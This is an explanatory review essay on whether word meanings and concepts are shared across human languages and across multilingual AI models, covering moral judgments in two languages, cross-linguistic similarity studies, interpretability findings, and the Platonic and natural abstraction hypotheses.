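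Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, describe a dilemma in which wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English but sided with them in Chinese. The researchers tested whether such changes come from the language of the story or the language in which the model writes out its reasoning. They gave nine models 847 dilemmas from Reddit and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection, using all four combinations of English and Chinese for the story and the reasoning.

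On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language shifted the share of guilty verdicts by 7.16 percentage points on average, and changing the story language shifted it by 3.46. The shifts on the Chinese dilemmas were almost the same (6.88 and 3.34). These are net shifts, so verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out. On the Chinese dilemmas, however, changing the reasoning language reversed between 0.56 and 1.08 times as many individual verdicts as changing the story language, depending on the model. The story language therefore affected individual verdicts at least about as much as the reasoning language did, but it did not consistently make the models harsher or more lenient.

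Nan Li and colleagues also fitted an equation like the one above, with weights for considerations such as care, equality and loyalty. The order of the weights was similar in all four combinations, with an average correlation of 0.88. The general harshness, b, varied more and was usually lower in Chinese. This suggests that much the same considerations influenced the models' verdicts in both languages, but that a guilty verdict took stronger reasons in Chinese. The length of the reasoning may partly explain this, because the Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts.

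Bilingual people's moral judgments can also change with the language they use. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which people who used a foreign language were often more willing to choose the option with the best overall outcome. These people presumably do not lose a concept when they switch languages, so if a model's moral judgments change between languages, that is weak evidence that it has different concepts in each.

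*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgments of 13 open-weight models with judgments collected separately from speakers of six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. The models may have learned less about what Hindi speakers consider right, but errors in processing the Hindi text would also lower their score.

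Qwen3.5-27B, one of the stronger models, gave reasons that varied less across languages than the models' judgments did. It appealed most often to consequences in five of the six languages and to duty in Hindi. Sualeha Farid and colleagues conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgments more than its moral ideas. This is plausible, but it depends on another model's classification of the written reasons, and those reasons may not be what produced the judgments.

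*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few tests that include freedom, as one of twelve values that the Chinese government promotes. The researchers used a language model to write dilemmas in Chinese, based on topics from the newspaper *People's Daily*, and translated them into five other languages. How much the answers varied with language depended on the model. Averaged over the twelve values, Qwen3-8B chose the favored option about 62 percent of the time in each of four languages. Mistral-7B's average agreement score was 63.55 in Chinese and 91.36 in Russian. That gap may reflect weak Chinese more than different values, since Mistral was trained mainly in English.

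Qwen3-8B's figure for freedom was between 55 and 58 percent in all four languages. The dilemmas all came from one Chinese definition, so this consistency does not show that the words for freedom mean the same thing in each language. A model could support freedom equally in every language even if its responses did not reflect what Russian or Arabic speakers mean by the word.

Sophie Wu and Andrew Piper used a more open task. They translated summaries of 14 novels, each from a different country, into 14 languages and asked people and models what lesson each story teaches, collecting 588 lessons from people. Lessons from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more similar to an individual person's lesson than two people's lessons were to each other, and readers generally preferred GPT-4o's lessons to human ones. But the models' lessons varied much less across languages than people's did. For one story,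 GPT-4o mentioned justice in 12 of the 14 languages.

Wu and Piper describe this as a loss of cultural variety, but people's lessons varied almost as much within a language as between languages. Lessons by people who used different languages had an average similarity in meaning of 0.42, and sharing a language raised this by only 0.011, which could be due to chance. Most of the variety missing from the models' answers is therefore the kind found among people who speak the same language.

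## Comparisons of whole vocabularies

Results from color chips, family trees and photographs of faces are hard to compare, so some researchers have applied a single method to hundreds of words of every kind, partly to find out which meanings languages share most. Some conclude that concrete meanings, such as "bird", vary least, but others find close agreement on number words and much less on "branch" and "feather".

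### Comparing patterns of similarity

Most of these studies measure representational similarity, which is how closely two systems agree on which items are alike. As an invented example, suppose researchers have scores from 0 to 1 for how similar three words are to each other in each of two languages. In language B, people use the words for "moon" and "month" in nearly the same way.

| Pair | Score in A | Rank in A | Score in B | Rank in B |
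|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, moon | 0.7 | 1 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Moon, month | 0.4 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Sun, month | 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 |

The researchers then correlate the two lists. A rank correlation uses only the order of the pairs:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs. The ranks differ by 1, 1 and 0, so ρ is 1 − 12/24, or 0.5. ρ is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. An ordinary correlation, which also uses the size of the scores, would be about 0.40. Real studies have far more pairs, since a list of 196 words has 19,110.

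The method is useful because it lets researchers compare pairwise scores across languages. Embeddings for two languages usually have different coordinates, so the numbers for "moon" in one can't be compared directly with the numbers for "moon" in the other.

But the correlation does not show what the words refer to. If "sun" and "moon" were equally similar to "month" in both languages, swapping the words for sun and moon in one of them would leave the result unchanged. The researchers also need a list of translations, so they leave out words without a counterpart. Scores that come from embeddings also reflect what people write. If encyclopedia articles about dogs are mostly about breeds in one language and mostly about hunting in another, the scores will differ even if readers have the same concept of a dog.

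### Sun, sea and salt

In *On the universal structure of human lexical semantics* (2015), Youn, Sutton and colleagues used dictionaries instead of embeddings. Like the researchers who later built the emotion networks, they treated two meanings as similar if many languages use one word for both. They chose 22 meanings about the sky and the landscape. These seemed especially likely to vary with where people live, so a universal pattern among them would be more impressive.

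The sample was 81 languages from different families and regions. For each meaning, the researchers looked up the word in a bilingual dictionary and checked what else it meant. Lakhota *wi*, for example, means sun, moon and month. The Japanese word for sun is linked to divinity and time instead, and the word in !Xóõ, a language of southern Africa, is linked to thirst and daytime.

Hyejin Youn and colleagues sorted the languages into groups by region, climate, terrain and whether they had a written literature. For each group they drew a tree that placed similar meanings on nearby branches. To compare two trees, they took three meanings at a time and checked whether both trees put the same two closest together. In every group, "sea" and "salt" were closer to each other than either was to "sun".

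The trees for the Americas and Oceania differed on 56 percent of these sets of three. Unrelated trees would differ on about 67 percent, because they would group the same pair one time in three. The two regions therefore share some structure, but not much.

The groups also differed from each other no more than random samples of the languages did. Youn and colleagues concluded that environment and culture had no significant influence, and that the structure comes mainly from universal features of human cognition and language use. In *Shared structure of fundamental human experience revealed by polysemy network*, Liang, Xu and Ran (2024) reached a similar conclusion from the meanings of 60 basic words in 61 languages. However, random samples from only 81 languages can differ a good deal from each other, so Youn and colleagues' test could easily have missed a moderate effect of culture or climate.

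Studies that use embeddings do find such effects. Lewis, Cahill and colleagues (2023), in *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages*, retested the same 22 words with embeddings trained on Wikipedia in 35 languages. For 20 of the words, languages spoken closer together had more similar patterns. Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, found that agreement between languages was higher when their speakers' cultures were more similar, as measured by 92 traits such as forms of marriage and ways of getting food.

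Bill Thompson and colleagues also calculated a measure based on shared words, which, like Youn's, had no reliable relation to culture. The two kinds of study therefore conflict mainly because they measure different things. A dictionary lists common and rare senses alike, while an embedding depends on how often people use each sense. Embeddings also fit people's judgments better. When bilinguals rated how closely Dutch and English words match, the measure based on shared words explained less than a sixth as much of the variation in their ratings as embeddings did.

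### Do concrete meanings vary less?

If concepts come from perceiving a common world, words for things people can see and touch should match best across languages. Liu and colleagues tested this with the program that had linked one Yoruba word to both "hair" and "wool". They called a meaning stable if tracing an English word into another language and back usually led to the same word. "Bird" was stable across their 1,335 languages, but "mercy" was not, because it often came back as "pity" or "poor".

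Concreteness predicted stability fairly well. About 88 percent of the stable meanings were concrete, but only 65 percent of the concrete meanings were stable. Many of the exceptions were words with extended uses. Words for "mouth" were also used to express "entrance" and "speak", and words for "knee" were used to express "worship". Even "bird" had an exact one-to-one match in only 687 of the 1,331 languages checked. In another 579, the word also covered something related, such as "dove" or "fly".

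Yihong Liu and colleagues measured whether words match one to one, not whether speakers relate the meanings to other meanings in the same way. The result for "mercy" may also be partly due to the program starting from English, which has several words for nearly the same thing.

Molly Lewis and colleagues reached the same conclusion by comparing how similar words are to one another in different languages. They sorted 10,000 words into ten equal groups by how concrete people had rated them, and translated them by machine. Within each group, they measured the distances between words in every language, then correlated these distances for each pair of languages. The correlations were higher in more concrete groups, and this relation was strong (0.82 across the ten groups).

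They found nearly the same relation (0.78) in 38,500 essays that native speakers of 35 languages wrote for an English test. Everyone wrote in English on the same 28 topics, so bad translations cannot explain this result. But the writers also grew up in different places, so the essays may reflect their countries as much as their languages.

Lewis and colleagues also grouped words by topic. Distances between words within a topic, such as "earth" and "sun", were more similar across languages than distances between topics, such as astronomy and religion. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people who speak different languages find different analogies and metaphors natural. But the difference was small. The average correlation was 0.058 higher within topics than between them in the essays, and 0.038 higher in Wikipedia.

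Thompson and colleagues found no reliable relation between how concrete a word is and how well its meaning agrees across languages. They studied 1,010 everyday concepts in 41 languages, also using Wikipedia embeddings. To compare a word with its translation, they took the word's 100 nearest neighbors, translated them, and correlated the similarities between the word and its neighbors with those between their translations. They repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two correlations. For example, the nearest neighbors of English "beautiful" include "colorful" (similarity 0.55), "love" (0.53) and "delicate" (0.51). Their French translations are much less similar to *beau* (0.22, 0.32 and 0.20), so the two words match poorly.

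The best matches were words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives, with scores from 0.49 to 0.84. "Food" scored 0.42, "dog" 0.37 and "water" 0.28, while "branch" and "feather" scored only 0.12. The researchers also matched English with itself, using embeddings from two different collections of text, and the average score was 0.53, so the score for "dog" is fairly high.

Thompson and colleagues attribute the high scores to internal structure. For example, "five" has the same relation to "ten" in any language that counts in tens. Even small irregularities lower the scores. The Danish word for 70, *halvfjerds*, comes from "three and a half times twenty", and Danish numbers of this type match other languages' numbers slightly less well than the regular ones do.

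The high scores for relatives show that people write about aunts and daughters in similar contexts across languages. They don't show that languages classify kin alike, because a list of translations leaves out differences such as the five Hindi words for "uncle".

### Why the results conflict

Number words are abstract, but there are few of them. They can top a list of 1,010 everyday concepts and still barely affect an average over thousands of abstract words such as "injustice" and "democracy". So abstract words may agree less on average even though some of the words that agree best are abstract.

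The studies also differ in which word pairs they compare. Thompson and colleagues looked only at a word's nearest neighbors, while Lewis and colleagues compared each word with every other word in its group. A group of concrete words may include foods, body parts and tools, and in almost any language "elbow" will be closer to "knee" than to "soup". Such easy distinctions raise a correlation over all pairs, but they have less effect when only near neighbors are compared.

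Lewis and colleagues give a similar explanation, but their account of repeating the earlier analysis is confusing. They report "a small negative relationship between concreteness and semantic alignment" that grew when they used more words. Taken literally, this means the meanings of concrete words aligned less across languages, which is the opposite of their main finding, so the statement may be a slip.

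Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, seem at first to go further than Thompson. They compared 196 basic concepts in 81 languages and concluded that "socio-cultural" meanings agree more across languages than meanings related to nature and motion. They used embeddings from two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, and reported dissimilarity (1 minus the rank correlation). The table converts these figures back to correlations.

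| Group | Concepts | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socio-cultural | 59 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Grammar and function | 21 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Body, people and kinship | 67 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Nature and motion | 49 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| All concepts | 196 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

The name of the top group is misleading. The group contains the numbers from one to five, five colors, nine words for size and weight, "day", "night" and "year", actions such as cutting and washing, and "rope" and "road". Only "good", "bad" and "correct" are clearly evaluative words that could apply to conduct, and words for relatives are in another group. The result therefore gives no reason to think that people share moral concepts more than they share concepts of rivers and trees.

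Number words account for part of the socio-cultural group's lead. When Weiran Wang and colleagues kept only concepts that were in the same group under two different classifications, the socio-cultural group lost "one", "two", "three" and "four". Its correlation fell from 0.126 to 0.112 in mBERT and from 0.078 to 0.062 in XLM-R. That is a large drop for removing four words out of 59, though the group stayed ahead of nature and motion. This fits Thompson's explanation that tightly organized sets of words agree best.

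All the correlations are also very low. An overall dissimilarity of 0.91 means a rank correlation of 0.09, so knowing which concepts are alike in one language would barely help predict which are alike in another. The agreement was better than chance, because randomly shuffling the concepts always gave a worse match. But translation would be much harder than it is if the figure described people's concepts.

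The models probably explain much of this. Both date from around 2019 and were trained to fill in missing words in sentences, but Wang and colleagues gave them single words without context and took the embeddings from the last layer. Embeddings from earlier layers agreed better. In mBERT's middle layers, the correlation for the socio-cultural group rose from 0.13 to about 0.17. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* (Fu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher average correlation, about 0.40 across 53 languages, from comparing about 1,000 concepts with the rest of the vocabulary. It used an older kind of embedding, which gives each word one fixed position based on all the sentences it occurs in. The methods are not identical, but the languages are unlikely to account for such a large difference.

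The contrast between Wang's groups could still be real, since it appears in both models. But the correlations are close to zero and differ by about 0.05, and a model may simply represent common, regular words more reliably than words like "swell" or "louse".

### Ratings and drawings

Ze Fu and colleagues also asked whether languages agree more when researchers compare meanings along 13 dimensions that the brain is known to process: color, shape, taste, smell, sound, touch, bodily movement, time, space, number, thought, emotion and social life. They placed each concept on each dimension by its average distance from a few related words, such as "red" and "blue" for color. The average correlation between languages rose to about 0.56. Averaging over several words removes some noise, which would raise the correlation for any choice of dimensions. But these 13 also gave a higher correlation than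 about 99.5 percent of the sets of 13 that the researchers built from random words.

The 53 languages are mostly from Europe and Asia, so the researchers also used a database of shared words in 2,681 languages. Concepts that were close on the 13 dimensions also tended to be close in the networks of shared words, including in the 1,813 languages from outside Eurasia.

Fu and colleagues then surveyed people, which most of the studies above did not do. They asked 253 speakers of eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Spanish, to rate 207 basic words on the 13 dimensions. A pattern common to all the participants accounted for about 66 percent of the variation in the ratings, and differences between languages accounted for about 4 percent.

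This is good evidence that people agree on the broad make-up of basic meanings, but the test was easy. Nobody is likely to dispute that "red" has more to do with color than "think" does. The researchers also supplied the dimensions, so participants could not reveal one that matters only in some societies.

Speakers from similar climates gave more similar ratings, even after the researchers controlled for geography, culture and the history of the languages. The researchers propose that climate shapes what people sense, and therefore what their words mean. But eight languages give only 28 pairs to compare, and each language's speakers all came from a single country. The effect also appeared in ratings of emotion and social life, so the cause may be some other difference between countries that is correlated with climate.

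Drawings are another way to study people directly. *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts* (Pera, Martino and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.6 billion sketches of 344 concepts from QuickDraw, an online game in which players have 20 seconds to draw a concept while a neural network tries to guess it. Most concepts had a small number of standard forms, typically two. For example, people drew pizza as a slice or a whole pie, and fish facing left or right.

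Arianna Pera and colleagues measured how often people in each country drew each form, and built a network linking countries with similar habits. They built a second network from the embeddings of the concepts' names in each country's main language, and a third from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and behavior. The sketch network matched the survey network 32 percent better than the word network did. This figure is the median over many ways of comparing the networks, after allowing for the match expected with a random network.

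This comparison put words at a disadvantage. Australia and the United States have the same main language, so the word network gave them identical links to every other country, even though their drawings and values can differ. The result shows that drawings contain information about culture that this word measure leaves out, but that information need not be about concepts. For example, the direction a drawn fish faces may depend on drawing habits, and how people draw a phone may depend on which phones they own.

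Similarity between sketches also had little to do with similarity between words. For each concept, the researchers ranked all the others by each kind of similarity, and the average agreement between the two rankings was only 0.098. In the sketches, the closest match to a slice of pizza was a triangle. People can draw the two alike without thinking of them as similar things, so low agreement is weak evidence that words conceal differences in how people understand things. The players were not a representative sample either, since 41 percent of the sketches came from the United States.

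### Testing the dispute on people

Wang and colleagues predict that speakers of different languages should agree more about how socio-cultural words relate to one another than about how words for nature and motion do. Human judgments could test this, and some suitable data already exist. Fu's participants rated a list of 207 basic words much like the one Wang started with, so researchers could use the ratings to calculate how similar each pair of words is and compare the results across speakers of eight languages.

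Direct similarity ratings would be better because they do not depend on 13 dimensions chosen in advance. *Multi-SimLex* (2020) contains such ratings for 1,888 word pairs in 12 languages, though the pairs were chosen in English and then translated. Correlating these ratings across languages, separately for concrete and abstract pairs, would provide evidence on the dispute without relying on embeddings.

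A decisive study would have to separate concreteness from internal structure. Numbers and months are abstract but belong to tightly organized sets, while "feather" and "branch" are concrete but belong to looser ones. "Mercy" is abstract and also belongs to a loose set. Speakers of unrelated languages should agree better about feathers and branches than about months if perception of a common world matters most, and better about months if structure does. The researchers would also need to split the speakers of each language into two halves and compare them, since speakers of different languages are unlikely to agree more than speakers of the same one.

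The participants should include speakers of unwritten languages, whom Wikipedia leaves out, and some of the tasks should not use words. Barbara Malt and colleagues found in 1999 that people can name everyday containers differently and still judge their similarity in the same way. Having participants sort pictures or objects would therefore show whether a difference between two languages goes beyond their vocabularies, at least for concepts such as feathers and branches, though not for "mercy".

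## What multilingual AI models represent

A language model that learns from dozens of languages could form a separate set of concepts for each one, or a single set linked to the words of every language. A single set would let the model use something it learned from English text to answer a question in Swahili. Researchers have found a good deal of sharing between languages inside models, but the cause is less clear. The sharing could reflect concepts that people have in common, or result from the training data, which include many translations and a lot of English.

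### Looking inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer adjusts the embeddings it receives, so that the embedding of "bank" comes to reflect whether the sentence is about money or a river. Researchers can give a model the same sentence in two languages and check in which layers the embeddings are most alike. According to *When Meanings Meet* (2026), several studies suggest that early layers convert the input into a form that the languages share, middle layers work on it, and late layers convert the result into words of the output language.

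Similar embeddings don't show that the model uses the similarity, so researchers also alter the model's internal activity to see how its output changes. In concept patching, for example, they copy the activity for a concept from a prompt in one language into a prompt in another. If the model then outputs the word for that concept in the second language, it must be able to use the same activity in both languages.

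In 2025, Anthropic researchers described on the research website Transformer Circuits Thread how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They looked for features, patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognizable, such as a size or a language. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Other features tracked the language of the prompt and steered the model to the word for "large" in that language.

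Of the 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three prompts. Only 10 had enough influence on the answer to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three, so the model did not reach the answer in exactly the same way each time.

The interventions are stronger evidence. The researchers took features for "hot" from an English prompt and substituted them for the features for "small" in the French and Chinese prompts. The model then gave the opposite of "hot" in French and Chinese. When they replaced the features for opposites with English features for synonyms, the model gave a word similar to "small" in the language of the prompt. But they had to make the synonym features six times as strong as in the English prompt they came from, which is far from the model's ordinary activity.

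The researchers also measured overlap on longer texts in English, French and Chinese. For each paragraph and its translation, they divided the number of features that both activated by the number that at least one activated. If each activates 300 features and 150 are the same, the overlap is 150 out of 450, or a third. Overlap was highest in the middle layers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and describes this as evidence of "a kind of conceptual universality".

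That phrase goes beyond the evidence. Claude wrote the translations, which may follow the original more closely than a native writer would. "Small" has an ordinary equivalent in all three languages, so the experiment doesn't show how a model represents the five Hindi words for "uncle". A model could have one shared feature for uncles and a few extra ones for Hindi, or it could represent the Hindi words separately. Either would fit the results for "small".

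### The preference for English

In 2024 Chris Wendler and colleagues applied the final step of Llama 2, which chooses the next word, to the model's middle layers. These layers favored English words before later layers switched to the language of the answer. *LinguaMap* (2026) describes such results as "English-thinking" and includes Anthropic's study among them.

Anthropic's researchers drew a weaker conclusion, that the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku used genuinely multilingual features but that English was the default output. The features for largeness were connected more directly to the English words "large" and "big" than to their French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional features for the language. Wendler's method may also exaggerate the role of English, because it always returns a word, and in a model trained mostly on English, the word nearest to a language-neutral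 representation will probably be English.

Training a model without English is a more direct test. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20 and 90 percent of the text. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages:

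score = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

Here p₁ is the proportion of the feature's activity in the first language, and so on. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one equally active in two scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five scores 1. In the 12-layer models, scores were highest in the middle layers whatever the proportion of English. A model trained on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern.

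A shared space therefore doesn't require English, although the space may be closer to English when English dominates the training text. The score has a weakness, since a feature that responds to numerals or commas could also score close to 1. But when Abir Harrasse and colleagues traced how the models completed particular sentences, they also found that the middle layers used groups of features shared by several languages.

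### 101 concepts in 135 languages

Most of these experiments used a handful of languages. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (Mathewson, 2026) covered 135, using NLLB-200, a model that Meta built to translate between 200 languages. Mathewson took 101 basic meanings from the Swadesh list, a core vocabulary that linguists use to compare languages. For each meaning, Mathewson calculated the cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of the words in two languages, averaged across all pairs of languages. Cosine similarity is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

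Scores averaged 0.58 across all the meanings and ranged from 0.12 for "louse" to 0.91 for "night". Words for people averaged 0.77 and words for nature 0.72, while pronouns and words such as "this" averaged 0.45. Some of the variation among pronouns is real, since many languages have different words for a "we" that includes the listener and a "we" that does not. Mathewson attributes the low score for "louse" to the word's rarity in web text. "Bark", "lie" and "fly" also scored low, probably because each has more than one meaning in English.

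The average also depends on the method. Mathewson put each word into the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", even when the word was Hindi or Zulu. When the model was given the words alone, the average fell to 0.45, though the ranking of the meanings stayed much the same.

As in the study of emotion terms, each word's embedding also reflects its language, which can hide what the languages share. Suppose one coordinate is 5 for English "water" and 1 for English "night", and 8 and 4 for the Hindi equivalents. The Hindi word for night (4) is closer to "water" (5) than to "night" (1). But after subtracting each language's average, which is 3 for English and 6 for Hindi, "water" is 2 and "night" is −2 in both languages. For single words in NLLB-200, meaning accounted for 44.7 percent of the variation in embeddings and language for 25.7 percent. The remaining 29.6 percent was specific to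 particular words in particular languages. A real difference between Swahili *tumbo* and English "belly" would be in that remainder, mixed with the model's errors.

Mathewson also compared the model with a database of colexifications. Pairs of meanings that share a word in at least three language families had an average similarity of 0.37, against 0.29 for pairs that never share one. The difference was almost the same when Mathewson used only languages that have separate words for the two meanings. This could mean that the model has learned which meanings people find similar. But NLLB-200 also learned from languages in which one word covers both meanings, and learning to translate that word sometimes one way and sometimes the other could make its representations of the two meanings more similar in every language.

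### Models and listeners in three languages

Models trained on only one language have much less opportunity to pick up links of this kind. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages*, compared three models of the same design, one trained on English, one on Chinese and one on French. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language and compared the models' embeddings of about 1,650 matching sentences.

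The researchers used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best lined up the coordinates of each pair of models, and tested it on the other half. The average correlation for trained models exceeded that for untrained ones by 0.054 in the first layer, 0.154 in the later middle layers and 0.116 in the last layer. These differences are low, perhaps partly because the researchers had only about 825 sentences to fit a rotation in 768 dimensions. Even so, the models had learned some of the same structure from different languages.

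The researchers then used brain scans of 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers who had listened to the book in their native language. For each listener, they built a statistical model that predicted brain activity from the embeddings in the listener's language, and tested it on people who had heard the same passages in another language. The models predicted brain activity across languages slightly less well than within one, and in nearly the same brain regions.

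This is good evidence that people respond alike to the same story in any of these languages, but it doesn't show that their concepts match in detail. A sentence about a fox differs from one about a king in so many ways that listeners could respond alike even if their languages divide up colors or relatives differently. Zaid Zada and colleagues add that a children's book uses simple language and its translators tried to preserve the meaning. They do not take their findings as support for universal properties of language.

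### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that the representations in AI models become more alike as the models improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. As *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains it, the models converge because images and text are both products of the same underlying world.

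Some later evidence from language models fits the idea. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave 67 models descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word. The models that did well arranged concepts similarly, while the weak ones differed from each other. Models whose arrangements were closer to that of Llama 3 70B, which did well at this task, tended to score higher on other tests of language and reasoning (a correlation of 0.83). Llama's arrangement agreed fairly well with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are (0.78). But these models learned from similar kinds of internet text, so their agreement is weak evidence that any good learner would arrive at the same arrangement.

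*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger models can look more alike than they are. Embeddings with more dimensions have higher similarity scores by chance when there are few test items. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances of a high score.

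To correct for both, they shuffled the items so that images no longer went with their own captions, and recalculated the best match many times. They then set a threshold τ that the shuffled scores exceeded at most 5 percent of the time. A real score s above the threshold becomes

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

and a score below it becomes 0. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, for example, the corrected score is about 0.17.

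Fabian Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. On a measure that uses the whole arrangement of items, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. On a measure of how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors two models share, the correlation stayed near 0.85. This second measure needs little correction because two unrelated models would share about 1 percent of neighbors (10 out of 1,023) whatever their size. The researchers concluded that models converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them, and they named this version of the hypothesis after Aristotle.

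A correlation of 0.45 is compatible with some convergence of the whole arrangement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting for choosing the best match among many layers can itself remove a trend, so the question remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between local and global agreement harder to interpret.

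*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) is more skeptical. It reports a similarity of 0.864 between untrained language models, whose connections are random, and only 0.612 between trained ones. It concludes that the similarity left after training comes from shared design and data. However, untrained models may be similar only because they preserve which inputs contain the same words. Training could reduce that kind of similarity while adding similarity in how the models represent meaning. In Zada's experiment, where the inputs were in different languages, the trained models were more similar than the untrained ones.

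Models can also agree with each other and still differ from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with results from classic psychology experiments on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. When a program sorted the models' embeddings into groups, the groups matched human categories well above chance. But the models captured little of people's judgments about how typical each item is of its category, for example that a robin is a better example of a bird than a bat is. For most models, the correlation with these judgments was below 0.2.

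Shani and colleagues also found that models compress categories more than people do. They scored each grouping of the items by adding its complexity in bits to a weighted measure of how spread out the items in each group are. The models' groups scored better than the human categories. This comparison probably favored the models, because the grouping program works by minimizing that same spread and the human data had no embeddings of their own. The typicality result is therefore better evidence than these scores that models lose distinctions people make.

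### Where the shared space comes from

NLLB-200 learned from pairs of translated sentences, so its training rewarded it for treating a sentence and its translation alike. The training text of general language models also includes translations, bilingual web pages and loanwords. Mathewson found that words like "coffee", "radio" and "internet" had a similarity of 0.89 across 39 languages, compared with 0.80 for the Swadesh list before correction, because they are often spelled alike. Spelling hardly affected the differences within the Swadesh list, but the amount of training text may matter, since the 40 languages with the most resources lay closer to the common arrangement than the other 95.

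A controlled experiment shows that adding a second language to a model's training changes how it represents even English concepts. In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight languages. They lined up pairs of models using 3,000 common English words, then checked where 1,000 other English concepts fell on 50 scales, such as white to red. A second language might, for example, move "wedding dress" toward red. In all 32 comparisons, adding a language changed the positions more than retraining on English alone with a different random seed did.

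The changes were largest in the middle layers, which languages share most, but each concept's nearest neighbors hardly changed. Anjishnu Mukherjee and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of second language and training text, and did not test whether the changes affect what a model writes. Their results suggest that the shared space depends partly on which languages the model is trained on.

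A single shared space may also hide differences between people who speak the same language. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, cite research that found 5 to 13 distinct meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people. Most of those people assumed that others shared their meaning. Xie and Alanwar also report that no model tested has matched the conceptual diversity of a human population.

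To test whether training creates the shared space, researchers could train one model on Korean text by Korean authors and another on Turkish text by Turkish authors, after removing translations, foreign passages and loanwords. They could then train more models on both collections, with and without added translations. People who know only one of the two languages would sort pictures and objects to show researchers where the two groups' concepts match and differ.

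| How speakers sort the items | If training manufactures the shared space | If the space reflects concepts people share |
|---|---|---|
| Alike in both groups | Models agree only when training includes translations | Models agree without translations |
| Differently | Translations make the models agree anyway | Models differ as the speakers do |

The items that speakers sort differently would be the most informative. Translations could make a model treat two words as equivalent even though the people who use them do not. Translations could also strengthen an agreement that already exists, which would make the results mixed. Zada's three models are the closest to this experiment so far, but their test sentences all came from one translated book, and nobody checked the models against cases where the speakers' concepts differ. Languages such as Yélî Dnye would test the idea hardest, but they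 have far too little text to train a model.

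## The natural abstraction hypothesis

Language models may represent many languages in similar ways because their training text is full of translations. Another possible reason is that the world itself favors some concepts, so any capable learner ends up with them. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

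The standard example is a gas in a sealed box. Each collision magnifies any uncertainty about how the molecules are moving, and soon nobody can predict any molecule's path. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box still help with prediction, because collisions don't change them. Wentworth (2025), in *The Plan*, argues that this holds for a human, an alien and a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas, not the observer.

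The hypothesis combines three claims:

- Abstractability: for most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system.
- Human-compatibility: the summaries that hold this information are the concepts people ordinarily use.
- Convergence: many different kinds of mind learn to use roughly the same summaries.

Evidence from the world's languages bears mainly on human-compatibility, because the hypothesis's other claims could hold whatever concepts humans have. A gas could have a short summary even if nobody had ever thought of temperature, and machines could all converge on concepts that no human has. Wentworth originally wrote that the summaries are "exactly the high-level abstract objects/concepts typically used by humans", which presupposes that humans have one typical set.

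John Maxwell questioned the hypothesis in the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, because languages, cultures and even rival schools in one academic field use different abstractions. Maxwell proposed separating a "unique abstraction hypothesis", in which people and AIs arrive at the same set of abstractions, from a weaker "useful abstraction hypothesis", in which many abstractions are useful, but few enough that an AI's set will probably include ours.

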